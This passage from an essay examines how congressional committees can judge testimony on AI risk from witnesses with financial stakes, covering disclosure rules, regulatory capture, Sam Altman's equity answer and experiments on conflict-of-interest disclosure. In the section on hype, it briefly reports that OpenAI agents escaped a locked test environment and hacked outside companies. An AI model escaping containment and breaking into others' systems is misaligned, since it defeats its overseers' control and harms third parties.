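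Penalties for lying also help. If they grow with the size of the lie, the witness has a reason to exaggerate less, and the committee can correct for some of the remaining exaggeration. Lying to a congressional committee can be a crime, and a witness who expects to return next year has a reputation to protect. But penalties only work when someone can prove a falsehood. A company can be caught misreporting a test result, while a forecast that powerful AI is two years away could be wildly wrong without anyone having lied.

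A committee can also call more witnesses, but how much they add depends on their biases. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, studied a decision maker who consults two biased experts in turn. Consulting both always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, and a chance for rebuttal can bring out the whole truth. If they share the same direction of bias, the decision maker learns no more than the better expert would have conveyed alone.

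Congress often seats witnesses with similar interests together, which is less useful than seating witnesses with opposed ones. When Sam Altman and Microsoft's Brad Smith testified in May 2025, Microsoft had a large financial interest in OpenAI, so both had reason to resist many of the same rules. An Anthropic executive and an Nvidia executive would make a better pair for a hearing on chip exports, where their interests are opposed. In Krishna and Morgan's model, both experts know everything relevant, but real witnesses know different things, so a second lab can still contribute facts even if it shares the first one's bias.

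### Whether warnings are against interest

People who work at AI companies have said for much of 2026 that their products could be catastrophic. If those statements are against the speakers' interests, a committee should give them unusual weight.

Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei on October 5, 2026, shortly before Anthropic's listing. He asked how Amodei could invite Americans to invest while "warning those same Americans that your product could ultimately lead to their extinction" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). The letter cited Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and Amodei's own 25% chance of things going "really, really badly."

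Moreno called Amodei's approach "alarmist" and wanted him to talk more about defending against threats. But if Moreno is right that the warnings make Anthropic harder to sell, they cost Amodei money, which is a reason to believe he means them.

By Stan's account, Moreno himself wrote that investors were discussing a valuation of close to $2 trillion. The warnings evidently hadn't frightened them off, though nobody can tell what they would have offered without the warnings. A mention of extinction in a prospectus is weak evidence of what executives believe, since lawyers list almost every risk there. An executive saying the same thing on television is better evidence, since no securities lawyer requires it.

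A person can also believe the warnings and sell the shares without hypocrisy. Amodei thinks that the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI, that the right choices can make it very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Others can dispute all of these beliefs, but selling stock is consistent with them.

Many more people signed the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Amodei was one of them. The total passed 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if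 that ever became necessary.

Many signatories probably owned stock that a slowdown would hurt, but the letter asked only for the ability to have one later, which costs shareholders little today. Signing was also fairly safe. Anthropic's chief executive had signed, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a statement OpenAI published saying that the world may at some point need to pace AI. One more name on a list of a thousand hardly changes the odds of a law, so even a signatory with $40 million in stock was risking very little of it.

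The letter is still good evidence that worry is common inside these companies. People who thought the danger was imaginary would have been much less likely to sign, and the signatories work for rivals whose interests differ. The letter is weaker evidence that the danger is real. A thousand signatures count for far less than a thousand independent judgments would, because the signatories read the same papers and talk to each other, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to join a lab known for safety.

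Actions that require a sacrifice are harder to fake. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives." Anthropic has delayed training its next model by six weeks, which gives competitors time to catch up. Amodei also says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but outsiders would need figures to judge that claim.

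### Hype and regulatory capture

Critics argue that the warnings serve the companies. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of using frightening scenarios as marketing and of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance.

A company's warning about its own AI may be hype, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and customers and investors pay for power. This is plausible for some warnings. For example, a company that says its model can find security flaws nobody else has found is also advertising the model. Hype is a much less plausible motive for warning that a company can't control its products. In July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs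 face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). That news would make a bank more wary of giving such agents access to its accounts. But the victims could have revealed the break-ins themselves, so OpenAI deserves only limited credit for candor.

Frightening Congress is also a risky way to advertise. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency" after the warnings from Anthropic insiders. According to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders are pushing a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal safeguards exist. A company that only wanted publicity could have promised cures for cancer instead. But the risk is small if executives expect Congress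 to do nothing, and by early December it had passed no new law.

Warnings may help more with hiring than with sales. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, an OpenAI investor told Curi (2026) that chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers, some of whom have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei similarly writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices. An executive therefore has a commercial reason to sound worried, but only because researchers care about the danger, and hype doesn't explain why they care.

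Some critics point to the companies' finances. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic called for a slower race while it was winning, making a profit and preparing to go public. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are burning through so much money. Either could be true, but if both success and financial strain count as proof of a selfish motive, a listener can't infer the motive from the finances alone.

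Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made this charge against Amodei's November plan. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so a listener should ask about his interests as well.

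Sacks's argument is strongest for audits and risk assessments, whose cost doesn't rise much with a company's size. Whether they would hurt small companies depends on whom the law covers. Amodei's proposal covers frontier AI, and Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that he has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for smaller companies away from the frontier. Sacks could fairly reply that exemptions may not survive. Some safety advocates want rules for small models too, especially those that anyone can download and modify, and extending the rules to them would make the charge of regulatory capture more accurate.

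The argument doesn't fit the rest of the plan well. Amodei suggests making labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and giving the government power to block training or releases. Unlike a fixed cost, a delay costs a company more the more it would have earned in the meantime, so it falls hardest on the largest labs. It could still suit Anthropic, because if every lab waits equally, the leader stays ahead.

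Support from other labs doesn't settle the matter. On the day Amodei published his plan, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on superintelligence, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation." All of them work for large companies that could afford to comply, so they are biased in the same direction on whether the rules favor large companies. A committee would learn more about that from a startup that would have to follow the rules.

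In September, Sacks proposed that the labs show their sincerity by slowing down voluntarily and asking for nothing in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Clark replied that no company can solve the problem alone (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*). A lab that slows down alone loses customers, so a sincere executive and a cynical one might both refuse. Refusal is therefore a poor test of sincerity, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. A partial slowdown such as Anthropic's six-week delay is somewhat more informative, because a cynic would have less reason to do it.

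A company's private requests are a better test than either. In October Politico published the draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting on Capitol Hill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court, which would have to consider the harm to the developer. The draft would also have stopped states from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

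Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned an existing proposal into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out things the company wanted. He also promised to revise the part about state law. That is a reasonable defense of an early draft. But a company that publicly describes an emergency while privately circulating a weak bill risks much less by issuing its warnings, since Congress might act on them by passing that bill.

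Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal raised a similar problem in an October letter to administration officials. According to 李's summary of the letter in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, a Chinese market-news report, a White House draft in May would have required a 60-day government evaluation of frontier models, but the evaluation became voluntary after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. The senators relied on press reports, and the executives may have objected to the details rather than to mandatory testing itself. But if Anthropic did oppose mandatory testing that spring, Amodei's public call for it in June deserves less weight.

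The leaked bill also counts against the capture theory in its usual form. A company trying to crush startups with regulation would ask for expensive rules, but Anthropic's draft was lenient. The draft looks more like ordinary self-protection by a company that had recently fought with the government. A committee can reasonably believe that Anthropic's staff are worried and still doubt the law their company prefers. It could ask each witness which policy would most reduce the danger she describes, what it would cost her company, and whether her company has supported it in private.

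### Judging a claim by its source

Company staff sometimes object that dismissing a claim because of who made it is a fallacy, known as the genetic fallacy. The objection is right when the speaker has given reasons that the audience can check. Anyone can check Sacks's point about fixed costs by comparing the price of an audit with a startup's revenue, and the result doesn't depend on who made the point. Likewise, showing that Anthropic would profit from a law doesn't show that the law is bad or that the danger is imaginary.

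The objection fails when the only evidence is the speaker's word. If an employee says that her company tested a model and it passed, and nobody else can see the results, the committee has to consider how likely she would be to say so if the model had failed.

Most testimony falls between these cases. A witness may give a sound argument from true facts and leave out the facts that point the other way. Checking the argument won't reveal these omissions, so the committee should look harder for them when the witness has a stake in the outcome.

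Even a justified discount should only weaken the evidence, not reverse it. The employee in the first example had a ratio of 1.4, so her reassurance was still slight evidence that the model was safe. A listener who concludes that a model is dangerous because someone with stock called it safe is making a mistake, unless she has reason to think the witness would say this more often about dangerous models than about safe ones.

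## What witnesses and commenters have to disclose

A committee can take a witness's stock into account only if it knows about it, and no general rule of the US Congress requires witnesses to disclose it. The House of Representatives requires outside witnesses to file a disclosure form, but the form has no question about shares. The Senate has no such form. People who comment on rules or lobby officials face other requirements, most of which cover their organization's money but not their personal finances.

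### The House form

The House's "Truth in Testimony" requirement, in clause 2(g)(5) of House Rule XI, applies to everyone who testifies in a nongovernmental capacity. The House wrote it to address government funding rather than equity stakes. According to *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, a review by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, witnesses already had to list federal grants and contracts by 2014, when The New York Times reported that foreign governments were giving Washington think tanks millions of dollars. Experts from those think tanks often testify, so in 2015 the House added foreign government payments to the list.

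Logan Graham leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models. On December 17, 2025, he testified to two subcommittees of the House Homeland Security Committee about AI and cybersecurity. The table compares the rule's requirements with the answers on his House *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form*.

| What the witness must provide | Graham's answer |
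|---|---|
| A curriculum vitae | Attached |
| Federal grants and contracts from the past 36 months that relate to the hearing's subject, with sources and amounts | None |
| Contracts, grants and payments from foreign governments over the same period that relate to the subject, with countries and amounts | None |
| Any organization with an interest in the subject for which the witness is a fiduciary | "N/A" |
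| Personal stock or options | No such question |

The two questions about money cover the witness and any organization the witness represents. Graham was representing Anthropic, so he answered for the company.

The fiduciary question comes closest to asking about a personal interest. A fiduciary has a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit, and the rule lists directors, officers, advisors and resident agents as examples. Anthropic had an interest in a hearing on AI and cybersecurity, so one of its directors would have had to name the company. Graham's "N/A" is a reasonable answer from someone who runs a team and holds no such office, although the list is open-ended and American law gives even ordinary employees some duty of loyalty. The subcommittees would have learned little about his finances from a different answer, because a director may own no shares and an engineer who holds no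 office may own millions of dollars' worth.

Graham went beyond what the rule required by describing Anthropic's unpaid agreements to let two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, test its models before release. A witness could volunteer her stock holdings in the same way. Graham did not mention any stock, but this is no sign of concealment, since nobody had asked about it and the form does not show whether he owned any.

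The witness also decides which contracts are related to the hearing. Graham described his subject as AI-enabled cyber threats and a Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic had disrupted, which is narrower than the hearing's title, "The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape." Five months earlier, Anthropic had announced an agreement with the Defense Department, worth up to $200 million, to develop AI for national security. A witness could fairly omit that agreement under Graham's narrower description, though one who thought the hearing was about AI and security in general might have listed it. The case for omitting it is stronger because it was a prototype agreement, which federal law treats differently from an ordinary purchasing contract.

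The committee must publish the form 24 hours before the witness appears if practicable, and otherwise no later than a day afterward, so the public may not see it until the questioning is over.

Individual House committees may add stricter disclosure requirements as long as these are consistent with the House's own rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). The Natural Resources Committee makes witnesses disclose lawsuits that involve the federal government, and the Foreign Affairs Committee makes them disclose foreign government payments that they are still negotiating. Any committee that holds AI hearings could add a question about stock without waiting for the rest of the House.

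### How well the House rule works

POGO looked at forms from witnesses at three House committees between 2016 and 2018, when the rule was slightly different. About 10% of outside witnesses at the Foreign Affairs Committee and 26% at Appropriations had not filed the form. At Armed Services, no form was publicly available for about 77% of outside witnesses. That figure overstates how many ignored the rule, because the committee told POGO it had received some forms that it never posted. At Appropriations, seven witnesses said they had received relevant foreign money, but only three gave the details.

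These figures are too old to show how often AI company witnesses file complete forms today. The loopholes POGO found are more useful because the wording that creates them is still in the rule.

One gap in the rule is that witnesses have to disclose only foreign funding "related" to the subject of the hearing, and they decide what counts as related. The Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, listed more than a dozen foreign governments and state-owned companies among its large donors, including the United Arab Emirates, which gave at least $1 million in 2017. None of the forms that POGO found from the Council's experts disclosed any foreign funding. One of those experts testified on defeating terrorism in Syria, where the Emirates had been involved in the civil war. Under the rule, the experts could say that no donor had paid for work on the specific subject of the hearing.

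A witness has to disclose an organization's funding only if she represents that organization. A spokesman for the House Rules Committee told the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) that this depends on the invitation, so an expert whom a committee invites as an individual doesn't have to disclose her employer's funding. Witnesses from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, wrote that they were giving personal views, though committees almost always introduced them by their Brookings titles. They also attached links to Brookings' list of donors, so readers could still look up its funding.

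An AI company employee with a second post could also testify as an individual. Tarun Chhabra, for example, listed two posts in his written testimony to the Senate, his job at Anthropic and his fellowship at the Hoover Institution. If a House committee invited someone with two such posts to testify in a personal capacity, that person would not have to list the company's federal contracts. A question about stock would be harder to avoid, because the shares belong to the witness in either capacity.

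The rule is also weak on enforcement. POGO found no penalty for breaking it, except that a member of Congress might criticize the witness on the House floor. Members can use a violation to challenge a bill that comes out of the hearing, but according to the Congressional Research Service, only a committee member can object, and only if someone raised the objection in committee in time and the committee handled it improperly.

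In November 2021 a group of House members proposed changing what witnesses must disclose and the penalty for not complying. Legilist's *Amending the Rules of the House of Representatives to require a witness* (2021) reproduces the official summary of their resolution. A witness who knowingly and willfully failed to comply would have lost the right to testify before that committee for three years. Witnesses would also have had to disclose certain contracts with foreign people and companies. But the fiduciary question about organizations with an interest in the hearing would have been replaced by one about organizations that had taken certain foreign money. A director of a purely American AI company would have had nothing to report under that question. The resolution gained 46 cosponsors and went to the Rules Committee the day it was introduced, but got no further.

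### The Senate and the UK Parliament

POGO noted that the Senate had no equivalent rule and recommended that it adopt one. The Senate's standing rules do require most witnesses to submit a written statement at least a day before they testify. This lets senators study a witness's argument before the hearing, but not the witness's finances. Senators can ask about those at the hearing if they think to and there is time.

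The UK House of Commons asks people who send written evidence to a select committee to introduce themselves and say why they are writing. An AI company employee can do both by naming her job and her company's concerns. The committee would learn who employs her, which is the most important fact, but not whether her stake in the company is worth $50,000 or $50 million.

### Sam Altman's answer to the Senate

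Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on May 16, 2023. According to the official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness what rules they would make if they were in charge. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable AI systems, safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, and independent audits. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules himself, and Altman replied that he loved his current job.

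Kennedy then asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. "No. I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI," he said. Kennedy was surprised, told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, and ended his questions.

The answer gave senators a reason to trust Altman's proposals. A licensing system might have protected OpenAI from smaller rivals, and a chief executive with a large stake would have had an obvious motive to suggest one. Later in the hearing, Senator Cory Booker called Altman's story fascinating and his values compelling. Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of AI companies who was sitting next to Altman, said Altman's fears about AI were sincere. Neither of them mentioned the equity, so there is no way to tell how much the answer impressed them.

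Altman did have an indirect financial interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, a startup investor he used to run, which had put money into OpenAI. Five weeks after the hearing, Robison (2023) reported in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* that Altman stood to gain only an "immaterial" fraction of his investment through Y Combinator. At a conference that day, Altman joked that he had thought about taking a single share so that people would stop asking.

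The answer came up again in court three years later. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, had sued Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for allegedly betraying its charitable purpose. When Altman testified in Oakland, California, on May 12, 2026, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged the truthfulness of his Senate testimony because Altman had not disclosed the indirect interest, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Altman confirmed that he had such an interest, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman's lawyers then filed a brief, quoted by Tech Brew, that accused Molo of making "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" during the cross-examination.

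The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit later that month, a $150 billion claim according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). The case was about OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled the Senate.

Altman's answer was literally true if "equity in OpenAI" means shares that he owned himself. In his defense, Kennedy had asked about Altman's income, not his investments, and the part Altman left out was, by his own account, trivial. But Altman brought up equity himself to show that he wasn't in it for the money, which worked only if listeners took him to mean that he had no financial interest in the company. A witness who offers having no equity as proof of disinterest ought to mention any exception, even a small one.

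American perjury law sets a lower standard. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer truthfully replied that his company had once had one, but did not mention his own past account. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because it was the lawyer's job to notice the evasion and ask again. A senator with a few minutes per round of questions has much less chance to do that, so a standard written question would help.

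Whether an indirect interest is trivial can also change. Its value depends on three numbers:

*value = fund's share of the company × person's share of the fund × value of the company*

Suppose a fund owns 0.1% of OpenAI and a witness owns 5% of the fund. At the $27 billion valuation that Robison gives for 2023, her interest is worth $1.35 million. At the August 2026 valuation of $852 billion, it is worth $42.6 million, if the fund's share has not shrunk. These percentages are invented, and Altman's may be much smaller. A figure is still more useful to a committee than a description such as "immaterial", because the committee can update it.

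Altman's investments in other companies may matter more than the Y Combinator interest. Molo showed the court a document listing Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (The Star, 2026) reports that these holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. GeekWire reported that Molo pressed Altman on his part in negotiating a $200 million data deal between OpenAI and Reddit, one of the nine companies. Altman said OpenAI's board had asked him to take part because he knew the background best. He also said he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate.

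If a new law lets OpenAI grow faster, companies that sell to it may grow too, and so may Altman's wealth. The court document gives values for the end of 2025, so it does not show what he owned when he spoke to the Senate. But it does show that a committee would learn little by asking witnesses only whether they own shares in their employer, since Altman could answer no today.

On May 8, 2026, three years after Altman testified, the House Oversight Committee asked him for documents on how OpenAI handles potential conflicts of interest. It singled out OpenAI's dealings with Helion, a fusion power company that Altman has backed. The investigation covers one executive and doesn't change what other witnesses have to disclose.

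### Comments, lobbying reports and the EU register

When a US agency proposes a rule, federal law lets any interested person comment and generally does not require commenters to disclose their finances. They can even comment anonymously on Regulations.gov, the main federal website for public comments. The lack of disclosure hardly matters when a company comments under its own name, because readers can guess its interests. It matters more when an employee writes as a private citizen, or when a professor who advises an AI startup signs with only her university title.

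Knowing a commenter's interests matters most when the agency has to rely on her word, as it does for an unpublished test result or an estimate of risk based on experience. Agencies can ask commenters to disclose more in such cases. In 2013 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety, asked people who submitted research on silica dust to reveal who had funded it. An agency that wants evidence on dangerous AI models could make a similar request that also covers stock holdings.

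Federal lobbying reports are more detailed, but they cover the company's lobbying, and nobody has to report what stock the lobbyists own. A company that employs lobbyists must report every quarter which bills and issues they worked on, which chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted, and roughly how much it spent. It must also name the lobbyists, who must separately report their political donations twice a year.

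Many company staff who advise officials never appear in lobbying reports. An employee generally counts as a lobbyist only if she makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20% of her working time on lobbying over three months. A researcher who briefs senators twice a year falls well below the 20% threshold. The law also doesn't count testimony to congressional committees or written comments in public proceedings as lobbying contacts. Excluding them makes sense if the aim is to expose private influence, since both are already on the public record, but it means the lobbying law doesn't fill the gap in the House form.

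The European Union's Transparency Register similarly lists the goals of organizations that try to influence EU policy, the laws they are working on and the number of people involved. Organizations that represent commercial interests must also estimate what they spend, while others must name their main sources of funding. The European Parliament generally expects interest groups to register before their representatives speak at a committee's public hearing. A member of the Parliament can therefore look up in the register roughly how much an AI company spends on lobbying in Brussels, but not whether the company's speaker would gain financially if an amendment failed.

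Company directors and top executives are an exception under securities law. A listed US company must publish the holdings of its directors, its highest-paid executives and its largest owners, and directors and senior officers must report most trades within two business days. Outsiders know the size of Jack Clark's stake from these disclosures. Because the rules are meant to protect investors, they cover the people who run the company but not most of the researchers and policy staff who talk to governments.

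### Policy papers

Officials also take advice from papers, where the authors' university titles can hide their links to industry. In 2025 the AI researcher Stephen Casper and colleagues reported that one AI policy paper had seventeen authors, five of whom had industry affiliations they had not disclosed. A legislator who read only the paper would have had no reason to ask about those affiliations. An affiliation may be anything from occasional consulting to founding a company, so the count does not show how many of the five owned stock. It also does not show that the affiliations changed the paper's conclusions.

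Many medical journals use a standard disclosure form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Like the House form, it covers the past 36 months and has an item for fiduciary roles. Unlike the House form, it also has an item for stock and stock options, though it doesn't require authors to give a value. The House could close the most obvious gap in its own form by copying that item.

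### A model disclosure for witnesses

A witness could tell a committee most of what it needs to know about her stock in a few sentences. A standard version might read:

> I hold [type of holding] in [company], directly or through a fund, trust or close family member. At [price] on [date], it was worth between [lower figure] and [upper figure]. I [can sell it now / cannot sell it until (date)]. I have [not pledged to give any of it away / made a (binding or non-binding) pledge to give away (share) of it].

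She would repeat this for any other company with a substantial interest in the hearing's subject, including her employer's suppliers, customers and competitors. That would cover holdings like Altman's and shares that a former OpenAI employee kept after moving to Anthropic.

**Type of holding.** Someone with options should disclose the price at which she can buy the shares, because options and restricted stock units of equal value can respond differently to the same news. She should also disclose unvested awards and any grant the company has promised her.

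A range for the stake's value is enough for the committee's purposes and protects some of the witness's privacy. Senior federal officials already report their assets in ranges, but the top range on their form is "over $50 million," and Clark's stake at the offering price was about 400 times that. For AI companies, it would be better to use tenfold ranges, such as $1 million to $10 million, and continue them past $1 billion. If a witness is in the $1 million to $10 million range, a law that lowers the share price by 5% would cost her between $50,000 and $500,000. An exact share count would add little to that estimate because the 5% is itself a guess. A committee that wants to know how much the stake matters to her could also ask whether it makes up most of her wealth.

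**Restrictions on sale.** A witness who can sell her stock tomorrow has an interest in that day's share price, while one whose lockup lasts until February has more reason to care how investors will see the company then. The committee can also tell from the restriction whether a witness has kept her stock by choice.

A person who has promised to give away 80% of her stock may gain much less from a rise in its price than the size of her holding suggests. How much less depends on whether the promise is binding and whether she has already transferred the shares, so the disclosure should state both.

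Here is how it might look for a hypothetical Anthropic researcher who testifies in January 2027:

> I hold Anthropic shares and restricted stock units worth between $1 million and $10 million at the closing price on December 31. About half have not vested, and I cannot sell the rest until February. I have not pledged to give any of them away.

In 2023 Altman could have told Kennedy that he owned no OpenAI shares himself but had a small interest through Y Combinator, and given a range for its value. This would not have weakened his main point, and it would have given Molo much less to use against him.

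The strongest objection is that witnesses would lose some privacy. Disclosing a large stake on a public website could expose a witness to theft or harassment, and that risk might deter a junior researcher from testifying. Committees could reduce the risk by capping the public ranges at a lower figure for junior staff and showing the full range only to members. The House rule already allows them to redact details that would endanger a witness's privacy or security. Founders whose holdings already appear in a public filing would lose little additional privacy.

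Checking the answers would be harder. A committee can compare a founder's disclosure with her company's filings, but it has no independent record of a researcher's unvested stock, particularly at a private company. It could ask the company to confirm the range the witness reported, and the risk of prosecution for lying to Congress should deter most fabrication. The committee should let witnesses correct honest mistakes about complicated awards.

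A disclosure also does little good if members never see it. Staff could print it on the first page of the written testimony, under the witness's job title, and the chair could read it aloud when introducing her. Members might not judge her testimony any better, but they would know what to ask about. House committees adopt their rules at the start of each new Congress, so the next convenient time to add the requirement is January 2027.

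## What disclosure does to speakers and listeners

Disclosure is meant to help listeners judge advice, but in some experiments it left them worse off. Advisers who revealed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, and their listeners did not fully correct for the bias. In other experiments disclosure improved the advice, mostly because advisers could avoid the conflict or had something to lose by exploiting it.

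### The coin-jar experiment

In the best-known experiment, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) split 147 students into advisers and estimators. Each adviser examined a jar of coins closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value. An estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed its value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, but others earned more the further it was above the true value. For some of these conflicted advisers, the researchers printed a note in large bold type under the suggestion, telling the estimator about the incentive.

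Cain's doctoral thesis, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages for six jars, which really held $18.16.

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
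| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested values about $3.32 higher than they privately believed when the conflict was hidden, and $7.10 higher when it was disclosed. Estimators moved further from the advice after disclosure, but not enough to offset the added exaggeration, so their errors grew and their pay fell. The advisers' pay rose from $1.50 to $1.86 a round.

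The average guess after disclosure, $18.14, was very close to the true value partly by luck. Students with no reason to exaggerate undervalued the coins, so the advisers' exaggeration pushed guesses toward the truth. The average error still rose because individual guesses were widely scattered. The evidence about estimators is weaker than the evidence about advisers, because chance could explain the extra discounting and the fall in estimators' pay was of borderline statistical significance.

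Cain, Loewenstein and Moore followed this up in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Their main experiment, also described in Cain's thesis, had 261 participants and used four houses near the university that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested prices averaging $236,137 when the conflict was hidden and $255,394 when it was disclosed.

Sunita Sah repeated the house-price experiment in 2019, and FORRT's catalog of replications lists her attempt as successful in its entry *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Advisers again exaggerated more after disclosure. Much as in the original, Sah found that disclosure had little or no effect on estimators' guesses, their accuracy or how much they discounted the advice. But when she pooled the two studies, she found that disclosure cost estimators money.

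### Why advisers exaggerate and listeners adjust too little

Cain and his coauthors proposed that disclosure gives advisers a moral license. An adviser who would normally feel guilty about misleading someone may feel that it is acceptable once the listener has been warned. Advisers may also exaggerate to make up for how much they expect listeners to discount their advice.

Follow-up studies described in *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) support the moral license more clearly. People judged it less unethical to give misleading advice if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first. The evidence for strategy was mixed. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down because they thought a warned listener would reject anything too extreme.

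For listeners, the main suspected problem is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just heard. In an experiment reported in Cain's thesis, 112 students answered questions such as how many people lived in the United States. They first saw either 422 million or 141 million; the true figure was 281 million. The researchers told some of them that the number came from someone who wanted a high or low answer. The numbers strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

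Anchoring is a particular problem for testimony about AI risk, which often includes numbers that nobody can check. A senator who thinks Dario Amodei's 25% chance of things going very badly is exaggerated might settle on 15%, and one who thinks he is playing the danger down might settle on 35%. Neither would have any basis for the new figure except Amodei's. A committee could reduce the problem by asking members or staff to write down their own estimates before they hear the witness's.

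A disclosure can also make an adviser seem more expert. In one experiment, about 450 men watched an actor play a surgeon who described two treatments for prostate cancer. When the surgeon admitted to a bias toward surgery, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% when he didn't. The men who heard the admission put more trust in his expertise. Disclosing stock in an AI company might have a similar effect, since it suggests that the witness is an insider. Listeners care a lot about expertise. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 data sets covering 17,296 people. Information suggesting that the advice was good was the only factor that independently predicted how much weight people gave it. The analysis covers advice in general, not disclosed conflicts.

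### Pressure to comply

People sometimes follow advice they distrust because refusing it would be awkward. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired advisers with choosers. Each chooser picked one of two lotteries, A or B. Lottery A had clearly better prizes, which 98% of people in a pretest preferred. Some advisers could win a prize only if their chooser picked lottery B.

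Most of these advisers recommended B. When advisers did not disclose their interest, 53% of the choosers who received this bad advice followed it. When advisers disclosed their interest, 81% followed it, even though these choosers trusted the advice less and reported feeling more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about saying no.

The pressure fell sharply when choosers could decide without facing the adviser. In later experiments by Sah and colleagues, 84% followed the bad advice if the adviser disclosed the interest in person, but only 52% did if they learned of it from someone else. When choosers could change their minds after the adviser had left, the share who followed the advice fell from 88% to 50%.

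*Insinuation Anxiety*, by the same researchers, reports the effect outside the laboratory. A man on a ferry paid more than 250 passengers $5 each to fill in a survey, then offered to swap the $5 for a lottery ticket that was worth less on average. When he gave no advice, 8% took the ticket, and 20% did when he recommended it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they took it, 42% did. Many said they hadn't wanted to imply that he was biased.

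### How doctors and economists discount

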